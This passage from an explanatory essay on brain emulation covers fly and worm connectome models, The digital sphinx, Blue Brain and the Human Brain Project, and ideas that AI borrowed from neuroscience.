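The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had published code for the brain model, which Shiu and colleagues had already described in 2024, but had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. Outsiders therefore could not test whether a shuffled brain would have done as well. In a post reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote that the brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. This figure matches the result for the 106 types of neuron, where always answering "no" would have scored 87%.

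Critics included people who want brain emulation to succeed. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for careful definitions and agreed measures of success. Eon itself wrote that its results did not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour. It still planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, a deadline that falls in 2028. Nobody has a complete mouse connectome, and even the most optimistic plan for making one would take about five years.

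### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, biologists at the University of Washington released a deliberately absurd model that connected a worm's nervous system to a fly's body (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026, *The digital sphinx*). Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

The body had 148 sensors that measured the angles of its joints and how fast those angles were changing. Brunton and colleagues fed these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random combinations, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch or smell. The signals spread through the simulated connectome to 140 motor neurons. An artificial network then converted the motor neurons' activity into forces at 42 points in the fly's legs. The researchers trained only the artificial network, rewarding it for matching the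 recorded movements of real flies.

The fly walked realistically. Its joints moved through natural angles, and its legs stepped in the usual order. The worm's neurons fired in regular cycles, but only because the moving legs kept sending them cyclic signals.

Brunton and colleagues concluded that a model can reproduce an animal's behaviour without reproducing how the animal produces it, because a powerful learning method can make up for a modelled brain that is incomplete or wrong. They also argued that combining two accurate models is meaningless if the connection between them is unrealistic. In their view, the worm's connectome only supplied varied activity for the trained network to use, so a randomly connected network would have done just as well.

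The journal *eLife* published *The digital sphinx* in August 2026 and assessed the work as "valuable" and its evidence as "solid". The reviewers pointed out that Brunton and colleagues had not tried a random network. Without that test, it remains possible that the worm's wiring contributed something. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically and flies step rhythmically, so the trained network may have used a rhythm that the worm's circuits produce. One reviewer suspected that the same result would be harder to achieve with non-rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight.

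These objections affect what the experiment shows about worms, but not its main conclusion, because one example is enough to prove that realistic walking can come from the wrong brain. Another reviewer asked the harder question of whether Brunton and colleagues could have told from the results if the model was meaningful, had they used a fly's connectome and connected the senses correctly.

When the finished map of the male fly's nervous system came out, programmers outside laboratories used it to play video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* describes one project in which each frame of Doom stimulated sensory neurons, and damage to the player activated two dopamine cells as a learning signal. In another, Mario jumped around and kept bumping into walls.

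Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most did not show a complete path from the senses through the brain to movement. The creator of one that played Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, said that it could play only the one track it had learned. It hardly used its visual input. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or changed the connectome's connection strengths by backpropagation. Mineault considered the connectome "beside the point" in such cases, because the training could have produced the behaviour without it.

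### A fly model without training

The best answer so far to *The digital sphinx* is an untrained fly model. In October 2026, in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues simulated 172,433 neurons from a map of one fly's brain and nerve cord, using the equation and values of Shiu and colleagues. Two fixed rules connected the model to the NeuroMechFly body. One set how smells and approaching objects activate the sensory neurons, and the other set how activity in the brain and leg motor neurons moves the fly.

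Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odour hidden behind walls. Minnick and colleagues also ran the comparisons that Eon's demonstration lacked:

| Version of the fly | Odour sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---:|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
| Rewired, with each neuron keeping its number of connections | 5.80 (18%) |
| Without the mushroom body, a centre for smell and memory | 3.45 (11%) |
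| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 (7%) |

When they replayed the successful fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, the fly reached only 2% of the sources. It had therefore been responding to what it smelled, and it needed the measured wiring to do so. The model could also learn to avoid a smell it had previously approached when they let dopamine weaken certain synapses during the search.

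Before running the model, the researchers had also written down how 15 known pathways should behave. Seven behaved as expected. Several others did so only after the researchers added features that the map lacked. For example, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron until they added a connection to stand in for a gap junction.

Other results show that the model could find odours without working as a real fly does. A smell activated 68% of the neurons that store smells in the mushroom body, compared with 5% to 10% in a living fly. To correct this, the researchers had to weaken one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. Such errors arose partly because the computer had misidentified a transmitter, so a cell that inhibits others in a real fly excited them in the model. The chosen rule for leg movements also made the simulated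 fly turn away from the side with stronger activity, while a real fly turns towards it.

Doing better than a version with scrambled wiring therefore shows that the wiring matters, but not that the model is an emulation. An emulation's neurons would have to behave like those of a living fly, including in situations the researchers did not choose for the test.

### Applying neuroscience to a microprocessor

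Researchers who want to learn the brain's methods, rather than copy it whole, may fail even with complete data. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, because engineers already know exactly how it works.

Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its wiring and built a simulation that ran old video games. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's behaviours. They then studied the chip with the methods neuroscientists use on brains.

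One method is to damage a part and see what stops working. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested this on a simulated chip running video games, removing one transistor at a time, and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. Each of these transistors does a small general job, such as helping to add two numbers, and one game happens to depend on it at that moment, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that it is a "Donkey Kong transistor". The paper also found transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. The methods revealed real patterns but not the chip's organisation into parts that store numbers, do arithmetic and decode instructions.

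The methods may work better on a brain than on a chip, because damage to a brain region often affects many cells with related jobs. But the experiment weakens Kurzweil's expectation that better scans and recordings would steadily reveal how the brain works. Jonas and Kording had more complete data on the chip than anyone has on a brain, and the methods still did not explain how the chip works.

The same chip is also some evidence for emulation. The simulation ran the games correctly from the wiring alone, and its builders did not need to know how Donkey Kong worked, because every transistor is a simple switch whose behaviour engineers understand. Neurons vary much more, and nobody has measured most of them. Shiu and Minnick's models treat all neurons as identical, like transistors, which works for some fly circuits and fails for others.

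### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, tried to include the detail that such models leave out. He led the Blue Brain project, which began in 2005. In 2009 he said that building a human brain was not impossible and that "we can do it in 10 years".

Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, by the journalist John Horgan, describes Markram's dispute with Dharmendra Modha of IBM, who had simulated about as many neurons as a cat's brain contains. Markram accused Modha of "mass deception" because the simulated neurons were far too simple. Horgan thought the criticism applied to both men. Neither simulation had senses or movement, and their activity resembled that of a brain asleep or having a seizure. He argued that neuroscientists did not know which details a simulation could omit.

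In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, with Markram as its leading figure and a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. The following year hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management. In 2015 the project disbanded the three-person committee through which Markram had run it. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. By then it had produced detailed atlases of the human brain and shared software for researchers, but no simulation of a human brain. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

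Blue Brain's best-known result, from 2015, was a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a piece of rat cortex smaller than a grain of rice. A human brain has almost three million times as many. Later models from the project had a few million neurons. One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* referred to "the failed Blue Brain mega-project", which is fair if the project is judged by Markram's promise.

Lack of computing power was part of the reason. By Bostrom's estimate, simulating a whole brain at Blue Brain's level of detail would have required a machine roughly ten times as fast as the best supercomputer when the project closed. But a faster machine would not have supplied the missing data. Markram's team had recorded from many rat neurons and could model their electrical behaviour closely, but they had no connectome, so a program estimated the connections from the shapes of the cells. The fly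 modellers have the opposite problem, because they have the connections but must guess how the cells behave.

### Recordings, benchmarks and cheaper maps

Defenders of brain emulation reply that nobody should expect one kind of data to be enough. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a project that records electrical activity throughout the brain of a zebrafish larva and then maps the wiring of the same animal. Researchers could use the recordings to infer the properties missing from the map. The results of Randi and colleagues support this approach, because their measured signals predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

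Activating neurons one at a time to measure their effects on others is hard to do for large brains. Suppose experimenters could watch every neuron at once, and waited 30 seconds after each activation, as Randi and colleagues did. Activating each neuron once would take about 49 days for a fly's 140,000 neurons, 67 years for a mouse's 70 million, and 82,000 years for a human's 86 billion. Experimenters could divide the work among many flies, because flies have similar wiring, but they couldn't divide the work of emulating a particular person among many people, because no two people have the same memories. They would need a way to infer most neurons' behaviour from their appearance or chemistry.

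Another reply is that better tests can replace arguments about the word "upload". Eon says it is drafting a framework for judging how faithful emulations are. A good test would require the model to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done yet, as with the Ir94e prediction. It would also compare the model with simple guessing and with a version whose wiring has been scrambled. Minnick and colleagues did much of this by setting their criteria in advance and publishing the pathways that failed.

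Cheaper maps would also help, though they cannot supply all the missing information. With connectomes from many flies, researchers could see which connections are the same in every fly and which vary with experience. Mapping methods that also label molecules could correct wrongly identified transmitters. These are reasons to expect fly models to keep improving, but Google Research still describes modelling the human brain as "out of reach".

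### What AI took from neuroscience

Artificial intelligence researchers have borrowed from neuroscience since before their field had a name. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. The units in today's neural networks are based on this model.

The most useful idea AI has borrowed from neuroscience came from research on vision. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the picture. Others responded to the same edge over a wider area, apparently by combining signals from the first kind. Hubel and Wiesel found this with electrodes and well-chosen pictures, without a connectome. In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating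 layers modelled on the two types of cell, and later convolutional networks, including AlexNet, followed a similar plan.

Some ideas have also passed from AI to neuroscience. Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto drew on psychologists' studies of how animals learn to develop a method in which a program learns from the difference between the reward it predicted and the reward it received. In the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that dopamine cells in monkeys fired in much the same pattern as this error signal. The theory helped them interpret recordings they already had.

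More recent advances have drawn less on knowledge of the brain. The transformer came from research on machine translation, and most neuroscientists doubt that the brain can perform backpropagation exactly. A few researchers now use connectomes directly. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds a trainable controller around the fly's wiring, but given the findings of *The digital sphinx*, the controller's success at walking is weak evidence that the wiring helps.

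None of the main methods behind the AI systems of 2026 came from a map of a whole brain. Maps might still help with abilities those systems lack, such as lasting learning from a few experiences during use. But engineers would need the rule by which synapses change to copy that ability, and a connectome does not contain it.
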